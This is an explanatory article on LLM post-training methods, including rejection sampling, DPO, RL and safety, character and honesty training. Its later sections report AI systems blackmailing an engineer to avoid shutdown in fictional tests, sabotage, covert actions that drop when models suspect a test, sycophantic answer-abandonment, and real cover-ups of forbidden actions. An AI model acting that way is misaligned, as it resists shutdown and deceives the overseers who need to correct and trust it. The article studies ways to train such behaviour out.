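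The four responses about 91 start out equally likely, with the reward-model scores used earlier and β = 1. Fine-tuning first leaves A and B at 50% each, and DPO then moves them to 82% and 18%. DPO first gives A 76% and B 17%, and filtering out the wrong answers then leaves the same 82% and 18%. The order does matter with best-of-n, because the factor it applies to a response depends on the share of the current policy's responses which that response outscores, and DPO changes that share.

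The reasons for a particular order therefore come mostly from practical limits on training. For example, DPO needs a good response for each pair, and a policy that rarely solves a prompt seldom produces one.

DPO also starts from the probabilities the reference model assigns. Suppose right answers score 3β higher than wrong ones. The ideal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by e³, or about 20. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, the ideal policy is right 17% of the time. If fine-tuning has already raised the reference model to 20%, the ideal policy is right 83% of the time.

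SFT can also teach the format of an answer. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) always begins with SFT because it teaches the model to put an option number where the answer belongs, which both the later stages and the evaluation depend on. DPO is poorly suited to teaching a format, since its loss can fall while probability moves to text in neither the preferred nor the rejected format.

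### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta trained five successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model as new human comparisons came in. Up to the fourth version, it used only rejection sampling fine-tuning. After that, it ran PPO on the fine-tuned model before sampling again. Rejection sampling draws many responses to each prompt from a policy that stays fixed for the whole round, while PPO draws one response per prompt from a policy it has just updated. Repeating the rounds made this difference smaller, because each new round of rejection sampling also used an updated policy.

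Meta at first selected only from the previous model version's responses, but later added the best responses from all earlier versions to recover lost skills. It also found that the best sampling temperature changed with training. For the trained chat model, it was 1.2 to 1.3 when sampling 10 to 100 responses.

For Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with DPO and ran six rounds. Each round went roughly as follows:

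1. Annotators compared two responses to each prompt, usually from two different models. They rated how much better the preferred one was and could edit it to improve it further.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. For each prompt, it drew 10 to 30 responses from the best model available, usually the previous round's, and kept the one with the highest score.
4. It fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these responses, together with other synthetic data and a small amount of human-written text. For the largest model this took 8,500 to 9,000 steps.
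5. It ran DPO on the fine-tuned model with β = 0.1, mainly on the latest comparisons, and left out pairs in which the preferred response was only slightly better.

At each stage, Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

The reward model and DPO used different data because a reward model benefits from every comparison, old or new, while DPO works better on responses close to those of the current policy. The DPO pairs were still only partly on-policy, since they came from several models trained with different recipes.

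Meta changed the DPO loss by adding a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2 and excluding formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response. The end marker comes after the two responses have diverged, so DPO raises its probability in the preferred response and lowers it in the rejected one. Meta found that this could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly.

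The two stages also covered different subjects. Code made up 15% of the SFT examples but 7% of the human comparisons. Reasoning and tool use together made up 21% of the SFT examples and 6% of the comparisons, while general English conversation accounted for 82% of the comparisons. SFT thus taught more of the skills, and DPO mostly adjusted how the model conversed. Using only short texts in DPO did not harm the model's handling of long ones, provided the fine-tuned model already handled them well. Meta suspected that DPO took too few steps to disturb that ability.

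### Rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek used selected samples differently in training its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. It first fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand long worked solutions, then ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Once that training had nearly converged, DeepSeek sampled solutions from the resulting model and kept those that were correct, readable and in a single language.

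This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on subjects such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set. A second stage of reinforcement learning followed, covering general helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. R1's training did not use DPO.

In Llama 3, rejection sampling prepared the model for DPO, which then refined it. In R1, rejection sampling came after the main improvement, and the selected outputs were used to train a fresh copy of the base model. Filtering these outputs also let DeepSeek remove habits that the first stage's reward had not prevented.

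### Where DPO stands in 2026

By 2026, reinforcement learning with verifiers had become the usual step after SFT. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) calls that sequence conventional, but cites work in which starting with SFT did no better than reinforcement learning alone. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that a model given about three passes of SFT and then a relatively short run of reinforcement learning matched or beat one given about five passes of SFT alone in every area tested.

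Several developers now go from SFT to reinforcement learning without DPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the answer to every training prompt, so a reward model would only have added noise. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiers, then on software engineering, and finally on human preferences. For a larger model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes SFT and reinforcement learning followed by distillation, in which the model generates text and learns from the probabilities that several specialised teacher models assign to it.

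DPO is still used both before and after reinforcement learning. The open models Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiers, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) also reports preference training before four stages of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA sampled responses to questions about images, marked each as right or wrong, and trained on them with DPO plus a second loss that scores each response separately.

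Mistral applies DPO last. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online version in which the current policy generates two responses at a temperature of 0.7 and a reward model compares them during training. If the reward model gives one response a 60% chance of being better, the loss weights the two possible rankings by 0.6 and 0.4 instead of treating one as certain. Any response that falls into an endless loop automatically loses the comparison. Mistral found that online DPO improved agreement with human preferences significantly over both SFT and DPO on a fixed dataset.

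*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) applied similar online DPO to its vision-language model as an additional alignment step. The model's rate of endless responses fell to 3.8%.

| Model | Main stages after pre-training |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiers |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* | SFT, DPO with a second loss, four stages of reinforcement learning |
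| *Ministral 3*, instruct version | SFT, online DPO |
| *Ministral 3*, reasoning version | SFT, GRPO, online DPO |
| *Mellum2* | SFT, reinforcement learning with verifiers |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | SFT, three stages of reinforcement learning |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | SFT, reinforcement learning with verifiers, distillation from several teachers |

DPO and reinforcement learning are also more closely related than the table suggests. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that online DPO is equivalent to GRPO with two responses per prompt. If one response is right and the other wrong, the average reward is halfway between their two rewards, so GRPO raises the probability of the right response and lowers that of the wrong one with equal weight, as DPO does. If both are right or both are wrong, the prompt provides no training signal under either method.

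These reports come from developers who publish their recipes, and they don't cover what the makers of the leading closed models do. They also say little about how much each stage contributed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* points out that each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so researchers cannot use a single sequence to separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages. To separate them, researchers need to train some models with a stage left out.

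### Resonance: leaving out a stage

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) did this at Stanford in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*. They trained two models, called Resonance, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. They used reactions from US patents, 40,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the recorded product exactly.

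The smaller model started from Qwen3-8B and went through three stages:

1. **SFT on a teacher's explanations.** Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, saw each training reaction together with its product and explained how one led to the other. The Qwen model learned to write the explanation and then the product without having seen the product first.
2. **Rejection sampling fine-tuning.** The researchers drew eight responses per training reaction and kept the correct ones that were not too long. This gave 47,492 examples, covering just under half the reactions.
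3. **DPO.** They drew 16 new responses per reaction and paired a random correct one with the wrong one whose predicted molecule most resembled the true product. They used β = 0.1 and a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2, as Meta had for Llama 3.

The rejected responses are chosen to teach the difference between good and nearly good. The second model, Resonance-27B, started from the stronger Qwen3.8-27B and learned from the same teacher explanations. The last column of this table gives the smaller model's accuracy under a stricter scoring rule.

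| Training | 8B | 27B | 8B, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Teacher SFT | 31.0% | 79.0% | 26.2% |
| Teacher SFT, rejection sampling | 38.9% | 79.3% | 34.5% |
| Teacher SFT, rejection sampling, DPO | 42.8% | 79.6% | 34.9% |
| Teacher SFT, DPO | 37.1% | 78.8% | 31.5% |

Before any training, the 8B model produced almost no correct answers to select. With few-shot examples, it used the right format but its accuracy stayed at 1% to 2%, so formatting was not the only problem. Training on its own outputs after the teacher stage added another 11.8 points.

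Rejection sampling fine-tuning alone added 7.9 points and DPO alone added 6.1. If the two gains were independent, they would sum to 14.0, so most of what the model learned from each stage was different from what it learned from the other.

A shortage of preference pairs doesn't explain why skipping rejection sampling hurt the results. Aneesh and colleagues obtained 26,661 pairs without that stage, only 7% fewer than the 28,747 they got with it. But the shorter pipeline involved much less training. Rejection sampling fine-tuning updated all the model's weights and took 46 GPU-hours, while DPO trained a small set of added weights and took 20. They didn't give the shorter pipeline extra training to compensate, so some of the difference in results may come from the amount of training rather than the kind.

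The gain from the final DPO stage also depends on how answers are scored. The 8B model often gives an answer without closing the reasoning section of its output. The main scorer accepts these answers, but a stricter rule counts only answers that come after the section closes. Under the stricter rule, rejection sampling still adds 8.3 points, but the DPO stage after it adds only 0.4, which could be chance. DPO raised the share of responses that left the section open from 10.5% to 18.5%. The evidence for including rejection sampling is therefore stronger than the evidence for following it with DPO.

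The changes in accuracy also varied widely around the average, depending on the type of reaction. On reductions, which add electrons to a molecule, accuracy rose by 2.6 points with rejection sampling and another 9.9 with DPO. On oxidations, which remove electrons, it rose by 16.3 points with rejection sampling and then fell by 20 with DPO. The test included only 55 oxidations, so the fall amounts to 11 reactions.

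### Why the larger model gained nothing

None of the later stages measurably improved the 27B model, largely because it already solved most of the training reactions. After the teacher stage, 85.8% of its samples were correct, compared with 16.6% for the 8B model. The 27B model solved about two thirds of the reactions in all eight attempts. For those reactions, DPO has no incorrect answers to pair with correct ones, and rejection sampling fine-tuning adds little because the model already answers correctly.

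| Training reactions, eight samples each | 8B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| No sample correct | 48.2% | 2.8% |
| Some correct | 51.5% | 31.7% |
| All correct | 0.3% | 65.5% |

After trying several other mixtures, Aneesh and colleagues used fine-tuning data with more of the reactions that the larger model solved only sometimes. They also supplied the correct product for reactions it never solved. After training, the model solved 181 test reactions it had previously got wrong, but failed on 164 it had previously solved.

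The 8B model's 16.6% is well below its test accuracy because the researchers sampled the training reactions at a higher temperature and with a tight length limit. The 27B model's 85.8% is above its test accuracy, perhaps because it had already seen the products of those reactions during the teacher stage. It still failed on a fifth of the test reactions, so new reactions might have given it more to learn.

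Meta's largest Llama 3 model similarly gained nothing from training on its own generated coding data, and sometimes got worse, until Meta began running the programs and keeping only those that passed tests. The 27B chemistry model already had a reliable verifier, but it lacked problems of the right difficulty.

A developer can check this before running another stage by sampling eight answers to each training prompt and counting the prompts that get both right and wrong answers.

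### More reliable answers, less resistance to pushback

The researchers then sampled the 8B model nine times per test reaction. In a separate experiment, they told the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and compared the result with that of a neutral request to review the answer.

| 8B model | After teacher SFT | After rejection sampling | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample correct | 28.7% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
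| Most frequent of nine answers correct | 46.1% | 51.7% | 54.0% |
| At least one of nine correct | 63.8% | 67.4% | 67.9% |
| Correct answers abandoned when told they are wrong | 31.0% | 21.5% | 32.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected when told they are wrong | 6.3% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy lost, against a neutral review | 3.7 points | 4.1 points | 9.2 points |

Accuracy with one sample rose by 12.9 points over the two self-training stages, while the share of reactions solved at least once in nine attempts rose by 4.1 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model more often producing answers it could already reach. The most frequent of nine answers from the model before self-training was more accurate than a single answer from the final model. DPO contributed almost nothing to the rise in reactions solved within nine attempts.

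Under pushback, the final model lost more than twice as much accuracy as the model after teacher SFT, in large part because it had many more correct answers to abandon. It abandoned 32.3% of them, compared with 31.0% for the earlier model. If the final model had changed its answers at the earlier model's rates, it would still have lost about 7.6 points.

DPO looks worse when the final model is compared with the middle stage. Rejection sampling had reduced the share of correct answers the model abandoned to 21.5%, and DPO undid that. At the middle stage's rates, the final model would have lost about 4.8 points instead of 9.2. None of the training data included a user disputing the model's answer, so this was a side effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports a similar effect in Olmo 3, although most of its preference pairs came from other models.

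These results come from one task, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. Their significance tests cover the choice of test reactions but not the variation between training runs, which could easily account for a difference of a point or two. They tested pushback only on the 8B model.

### When the two losses are almost the same

In some settings the order hardly matters because both methods train the model to do the same thing. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to judge whether two questions have the same meaning. For DPO, they used the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect label as the rejected one.

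| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Three passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The usual order scored highest, but only 0.18 points above SFT alone. Each figure is the best result from a single run on about 40,000 questions, and chance variation in the questions alone gives a standard error of about 0.15 points.

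DPO did well from scratch here because there were only two possible answers. Let z_c and z_w be the scores that the model gives the correct and incorrect labels. The probability of the correct label is σ(z_c − z_w), so the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(z_c - z_w), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_c - z_w)\big)$$

The second is Feng and Yang's loss, which has no reference model. The losses differ only in β. DPO cannot move probability to a third response because there isn't one, and the model needs no earlier stage to make the correct label common enough to sample. Neither is true of open-ended text.

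They also used DPO to train the model to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen response and the model's own continuation as the rejected one. This improved on SFT by at most 0.28 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the original, about the size of the variation between random seeds. The gain disappeared when they added more rejected continuations for the same 65 poems. Each of the two experiments had either too little contrast between the methods or too little data to show much about the order of the two methods.

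### What a later stage undoes

Neither Resonance nor the GPT-2 experiments ran DPO before rejection sampling fine-tuning. In a loop, though, fine-tuning does follow DPO from the second round on. Llama 3's second round of fine-tuning, for example, used samples from a model that had already been through DPO. After the first round, the practical question is therefore which stage comes last.

The effect of running SFT after DPO depends on where the SFT data comes from. If the responses come from the policy that DPO has just produced, SFT trains that policy towards a version of itself with the failures removed, so most of what it learned from DPO should survive. If they come from an older model or from people, SFT pulls the policy back towards that source.

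Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) give a detailed example in *Limite 1B* of what later training can reverse. They built a one-billion-parameter model for mathematics by distillation from a larger model, then a short DPO run. The DPO pairs came from two other models, a strong one for the chosen responses and a weak one for the rejected responses. They then trained the model with two runs of reinforcement learning, SFT, and a third run of reinforcement learning.

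The DPO stage raised accuracy on three benchmarks by 1.9 to 5.7 points and lowered it on the other four by 1.5 to 4.9. It also lengthened responses on every benchmark. The four benchmarks where accuracy fell had the longest responses, averaging 45,000 to 65,000 tokens under a generous token limit. The accuracy test cut responses off at about 61,000 tokens, so truncation may account for some of the losses.

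The next stage, reinforcement learning with the same limit, made responses shorter than they were before DPO and raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks. Prignano and colleagues didn't train a version without DPO, so it is unclear whether DPO helped the later stages.

Olmo 3's sycophancy, by contrast, persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed DPO. A plausible explanation is that a response that hits the length limit fails to earn its reward, whereas a verifier that checks mathematics or code does not penalise agreeing with the user. Later training can correct a side effect only if the side effect changes the score. This favours putting the stage that scores conversation last, as Mistral does, but any new side effects of that stage then remain in the finished model.

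### Restarting or continuing in each round

A developer who runs several rounds also has to choose whether to continue training the latest model or return to an early checkpoint and train it on the improved data.

When a developer restarts, as in *STaR*, only the data carry over. Suppose DPO has taught a policy to avoid the false reason why 91 is not prime. The next round's samples will rarely contain that reason, so a fresh model fine-tuned on them will learn to give it less often. But the fresh model isn't trained on the rejected responses, and it may still produce the false reason because its pre-training makes it likely. Any other changes to the old weights are also lost unless they show in the samples. These include damage to unrelated skills, which is why Singh and colleagues found that restarting preserved those skills better.

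Meta restarted from the base model for each new version of Llama 2, and fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama 3 model again with each round's data. DeepSeek also returned to the base model between R1's two stages of reinforcement learning. All three projects had the resources to do this, and datasets broad enough to rebuild the assistant from scratch.

Restarting adds a lot of compute to a narrower project. In Resonance, going back to the pre-trained model would have meant repeating the teacher stage, which took 80 of the 8B model's 147 GPU-hours of training. Aneesh and colleagues continued from the latest weights, as Pang and colleagues did in their four rounds of DPO on mathematics. Continuing keeps both the skills that the new data don't cover and every side effect of earlier rounds.

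One compromise is to average the weights of an older and a newer model. When reinforcement learning became unstable and stopped improving Limite, Prignano and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model on problems in its weak areas, using solutions from stronger models and from the model itself. They then averaged the result with the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning. They wanted to add new skills while preserving the sampling behaviour the model had learned through reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by up to 11 points, but they had also doubled the permitted response length, so averaging explains only part of the gain.

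Restarting also lets a developer make two assistants from one base model without carrying the learned behaviour of one into the other. Mistral trained its reasoning models from the pre-trained checkpoint instead of from the finished instruct models. Mellum 2's two versions have separate SFT checkpoints, and each is trained with reinforcement learning separately.

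## What has the loop done for safety, honesty and character?

There is no answer key for how a model should refuse a dangerous request, or for what it should do if it discovers that its operators plan to replace it. The best response may also be so rare that 16 samples never include it. Developers have therefore changed how the model writes its responses as well as how they select them. They give it written instructions or have it revise a first attempt, then train it on the final response with the instructions or first attempt removed from the prompt.

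### Critique and revision

The supervised stage of Constitutional AI, from 2022, relied on rewriting. Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful, which tended to comply with harmful requests. The stage had four steps:

1. The model answered a request written to provoke a harmful reply.
2. It received its own answer together with one principle, drawn at random from the list, and wrote a criticism.
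3. It rewrote the answer to deal with the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 ran four times per request.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the requests and the rewritten answers, leaving out the criticisms. They added ordinary helpful answers so that the new model would stay useful.

Crowdworkers compared the models in conversation and found the model trained on the revisions less harmful than the helpful-only one, but more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human judgements of harm. No scorer had picked among the revisions, so the improvement had to come from the rewriting. Anthropic then added a stage of reinforcement learning in which a model made the comparisons.

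### How a deleted prompt improves the data

OpenAI instead supplied the instructions before the first attempt, as Guan, Joglekar and colleagues describe in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). A reasoning model without safety training received each prompt together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and reasoned about the policy before answering. A judge model that could also see the policy scored the results. OpenAI kept the high-scoring results, deleted the policy text from the prompts, fine-tuned the model on these prompts and results, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

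To see what the deleted text contributes, suppose that a model runs into a chance to sabotage a rival system. A judge removes every response in which it does so. The percentages here are invented:

| Response | Ordinary samples | After the judge | Samples with extra instructions | After the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits the sabotage | 22% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Declines without giving a reason | 70% | 90% | 35% | 37% |
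| Declines and explains why | 8% | 10% | 60% | 63% |

The judge checks only for sabotage, so it cannot change the balance between the last two rows. The extra instructions can, because the model is already able to explain a refusal and only has to be prompted to do so. They also reduce the number of outputs the judge rejects.

Deleting the instructions before training is essential. Write s for the instructions and x for the rest of the prompt. If s stayed in the prompt, the pushes from unfiltered samples would cancel, as they do whenever a policy trains on its own unselected output. With s deleted, they no longer cancel:

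$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid s,x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = -\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here the sampling distribution, π(· | s, x), stays fixed. Each step moves the model's answers to x alone towards the answers it originally gave to x with the instructions s. Researchers call this *context distillation*. The new information comes from the people who wrote s, and the method can teach only what those instructions elicit from the model.

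OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, resisted more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) than the older GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning stage.

### Refusals in the model's own words

A model can also write the chosen response in a preference pair under a temporary prompt. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, and compares two kinds of safety pair for DPO. In both, the rejected response was the fine-tuned model's usual reply to an unsafe request. The chosen response was either a human-written refusal from a curated collection or a refusal the model wrote when its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a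 conversation) told it to refuse.

Li and colleagues adopted the refusals that the model wrote itself. The human-written ones had high perplexity, meaning the model gave their words low probability on average. According to the report, training on them made the model refuse too often and forget other skills.

Unfamiliar text might do more damage because less probable tokens get larger updates in training. Raising a token's log-probability pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while one at 0.05 gets a push of 0.95. A refusal full of unexpected words therefore changes the weights more than one in familiar wording.

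But the example pair in the report suggests another possible cause. The prompt asked how to create a computer virus. The human-written refusal was an apology for being unable to answer "for now" and an invitation to ask another question, which would fit any prompt. The model's own refusal specifically declined to help with computer viruses. A model that learns the stock reply can easily produce it in response to a harmless question. People can write specific refusals too, so the comparison mixes the effect of who wrote the text with the effect of what it says. Li and colleagues also give no figures for over-refusal or forgetting, and their evaluation of the finished chat model has no safety category. Their report is an account of engineering experience, and it fits the general case for training a model on text in its own style.

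### Giving a model a character

Character training aims to give a model a manner and values that show in every conversation. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open recipe for it in *Open Character Training*. They tried 11 personas on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One persona was sarcastic, one was loving, and one, called "flourishing", told hard truths and put the good of humanity first. For each persona, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

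The recipe puts DPO before SFT. In the DPO stage, the chosen responses came from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which answered each prompt with the constitution in its context. The rejected responses came from the model being trained, which answered without the constitution. The label therefore depended on which model wrote the response, and no scorer compared the two.

The DPO-trained model then generated the SFT data. It wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, in reply to prompts such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues wanted the model to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

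A test of how firmly the character held started each conversation with a bland reply from the original model. The trained model then responded to "Tell me more". A classifier guessed which of the 11 personas had written this second reply. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be 1 if it always guessed correctly.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
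| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own writing | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The self-written data clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether it mattered that the model wrote it, because Maiya and colleagues didn't try the same quantity of reflections from the teacher. The ten-turn conversations may have helped simply because the test also continues a conversation.

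The trained characters also held up better than prompted ones when users told the model to drop role-play and speak as its real self. In another test, the model had to adopt one of two randomly chosen traits without naming it, and a judge guessed which one the model had picked. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the chosen responses, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity.

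They report little or no loss of general ability, except in the deliberately malicious persona. However, their table shows an exception on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The Qwen model fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one, and both drops are several times the standard error. Llama lost 3.0 and 0.5 points respectively, while Gemma gained slightly. A constitution that asks for candour evidently does not guarantee more accurate answers.

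The recipe works for whatever character the constitution describes, including a malicious one. The malicious persona's constitution prescribed advice that sounds helpful but misleads, and after training, Llama's score on the ARC-Challenge science questions fell from 59.2% to 41.9%.

### Teaching Claude why

In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic used these techniques to try to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4 (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). It measured how often the model took the unethical option in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

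They began by training close to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and responses to them, and a judge model removed the responses in which the assistant took the bait. Later datasets added temporary instructions, a rewriting step or a different kind of prompt. Claude wrote all the responses in this table:

| Training prompts | How the responses were improved or selected | Tokens | Unethical choices |
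|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test | Judge | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test | Temporary instructions, judge | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Scenarios like the test | Temporary instructions, judge | 85 million | about 1% |
| Users asking for advice | Temporary instructions, rewriting | 3 million | about 1% |
| Users asking for advice | Temporary instructions only | – | 19% |

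The second row shows the result of plain rejection sampling, which is surprisingly weak. Every training example showed the assistant making the right choice in a situation much like the test, yet the failure rate fell by only a third. Selecting responses with the preference model from Anthropic's reinforcement learning worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at distinguishing proper from improper conduct in such scenarios.

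The temporary instructions described an assistant that opposes deception, admits uncertainty, objects openly to rules it finds unjust, and leaves the final decision to humans. Claude behaved correctly in the selected responses with or without these instructions, but with them it was more likely to reason through its obligations in the visible reply instead of just doing its task. The last two rows of the invented example show the same shift towards explicit reasoning, which here cut the failure rate from 15% to 3%.

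Kutasov and colleagues also tried the opposite. For training only, they placed well-behaved responses after an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve the assistant's goals. This reduced bad behaviour further. A model would normally give a good response low probability after such an instruction, so training on that response changes the model more.

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma. One user, for example, runs cybersecurity for a power grid and asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. Claude drafted and revised the prompts, then answered them under temporary instructions. A fresh instance of Claude, given the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution, then rewrote each answer. Without this last step, 19% of the trained model's choices were unethical, hardly better than before training, even though temporary instructions had shaped the answers.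 Skipping the prompt revision raised the rate only to 2%.

So temporary instructions were enough for one set of prompts and nearly useless for the other. *Teaching Claude Why* doesn't explain the difference. The successful rewriting step resembles the one Bai and colleagues used in 2022, but with a longer constitution and a more capable editor.

Anthropic also trained models on documents that discuss its constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Models wrote these too, but they resemble pre-training text rather than answers to prompts, so they only loosely count as part of a loop. The most effective mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

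### Training for honesty

A model can make false claims because it is mistaken or because it is willing to deceive, and the two problems need different scorers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) addressed mistakes in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They sampled several biographies or medical answers per prompt, split each response into separate claims, and scored the response by checking its claims against Wikipedia. Another version used no reference text and scored claims by how consistently the model gave the same answer when asked again. They then ran DPO on pairs of more and less accurate responses. The resulting model's error rate was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers than that of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

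Deception is harder to score, because the scorer needs evidence of what the model believes or has done. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a written policy against covert actions, such as lying or hiding sabotage, and trained it with examples it had written itself and reinforcement learning. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. The rate in real use could therefore be higher.

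In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 designed the training. They took on ten failures one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and data, trained a model for about half an hour on one graphics card, and tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks without harming general ability.

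The best methods reduced all ten failures. Their gains carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, to simulated multi-turn conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. This is evidence that short, targeted post-training can make a model more honest on tests. It is weaker evidence that self-generated data can do so, because the agents could choose their own data and training method.

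### Do the gains reach new situations?

Kutasov and colleagues tested their models on a broader automated audit as well as the three scenarios. Training on scenarios like the test nearly eliminated unethical choices on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best on the audit. Developers who train on scenarios like the test also lose a good way to detect the underlying problem.

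Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer alignment data along with many other changes.

The transfer from giving advice to acting alone is impressive because the training data contained no scenarios in which the AI itself had something to gain. However, the test changed the role and format but kept the theme of the training data. To generate the advice prompts, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for principles that bear on it. Many of the users in the data can reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and the AI faces the same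 temptation in the test.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also refers to recent misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

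This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found. Their most obvious dataset failed to generalise, and they needed many attempts to find one that did. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 and measured success largely on fictional dilemmas, whereas Lindsey was writing about more capable models in a wider range of work. *Teaching Claude Why* itself contains signs that the training generalised narrowly. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, so the training had not fully taught the model to treat Claude's character as its own.

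It is also uncertain how long the gains last once other training follows. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model and found that the benefits of the constitution documents and the better fine-tuning data persisted. But they chose environments that reward harmless behaviour, which would tend to preserve the gains. Reinforcement learning on coding or research tasks rewards other things and could reduce the gains. Anthropic notes that the study by Chen and colleagues did not test for this either.

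## Can the model be its own judge?

Anthropic used Claude to write, revise and filter training data for Claude, with the company's constitution as the standard. A developer can go further and have the model in training score its own answers in every round, so that it supplies both the data and the labels. In experiments, this improved models for a few rounds before the gains levelled off, mostly in following instructions and solving mathematics problems. The gains depend on the model being better at recognising good answers than at writing them.

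### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues built the first full version of this loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. They made the grading examples by rejection sampling. A fine-tuned model graded several answers to each prompt, which people had already ranked, and they kept the gradings whose order matched the human ranking.

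The loop then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed chat model wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training gave four answers to each prompt.
3. It graded each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
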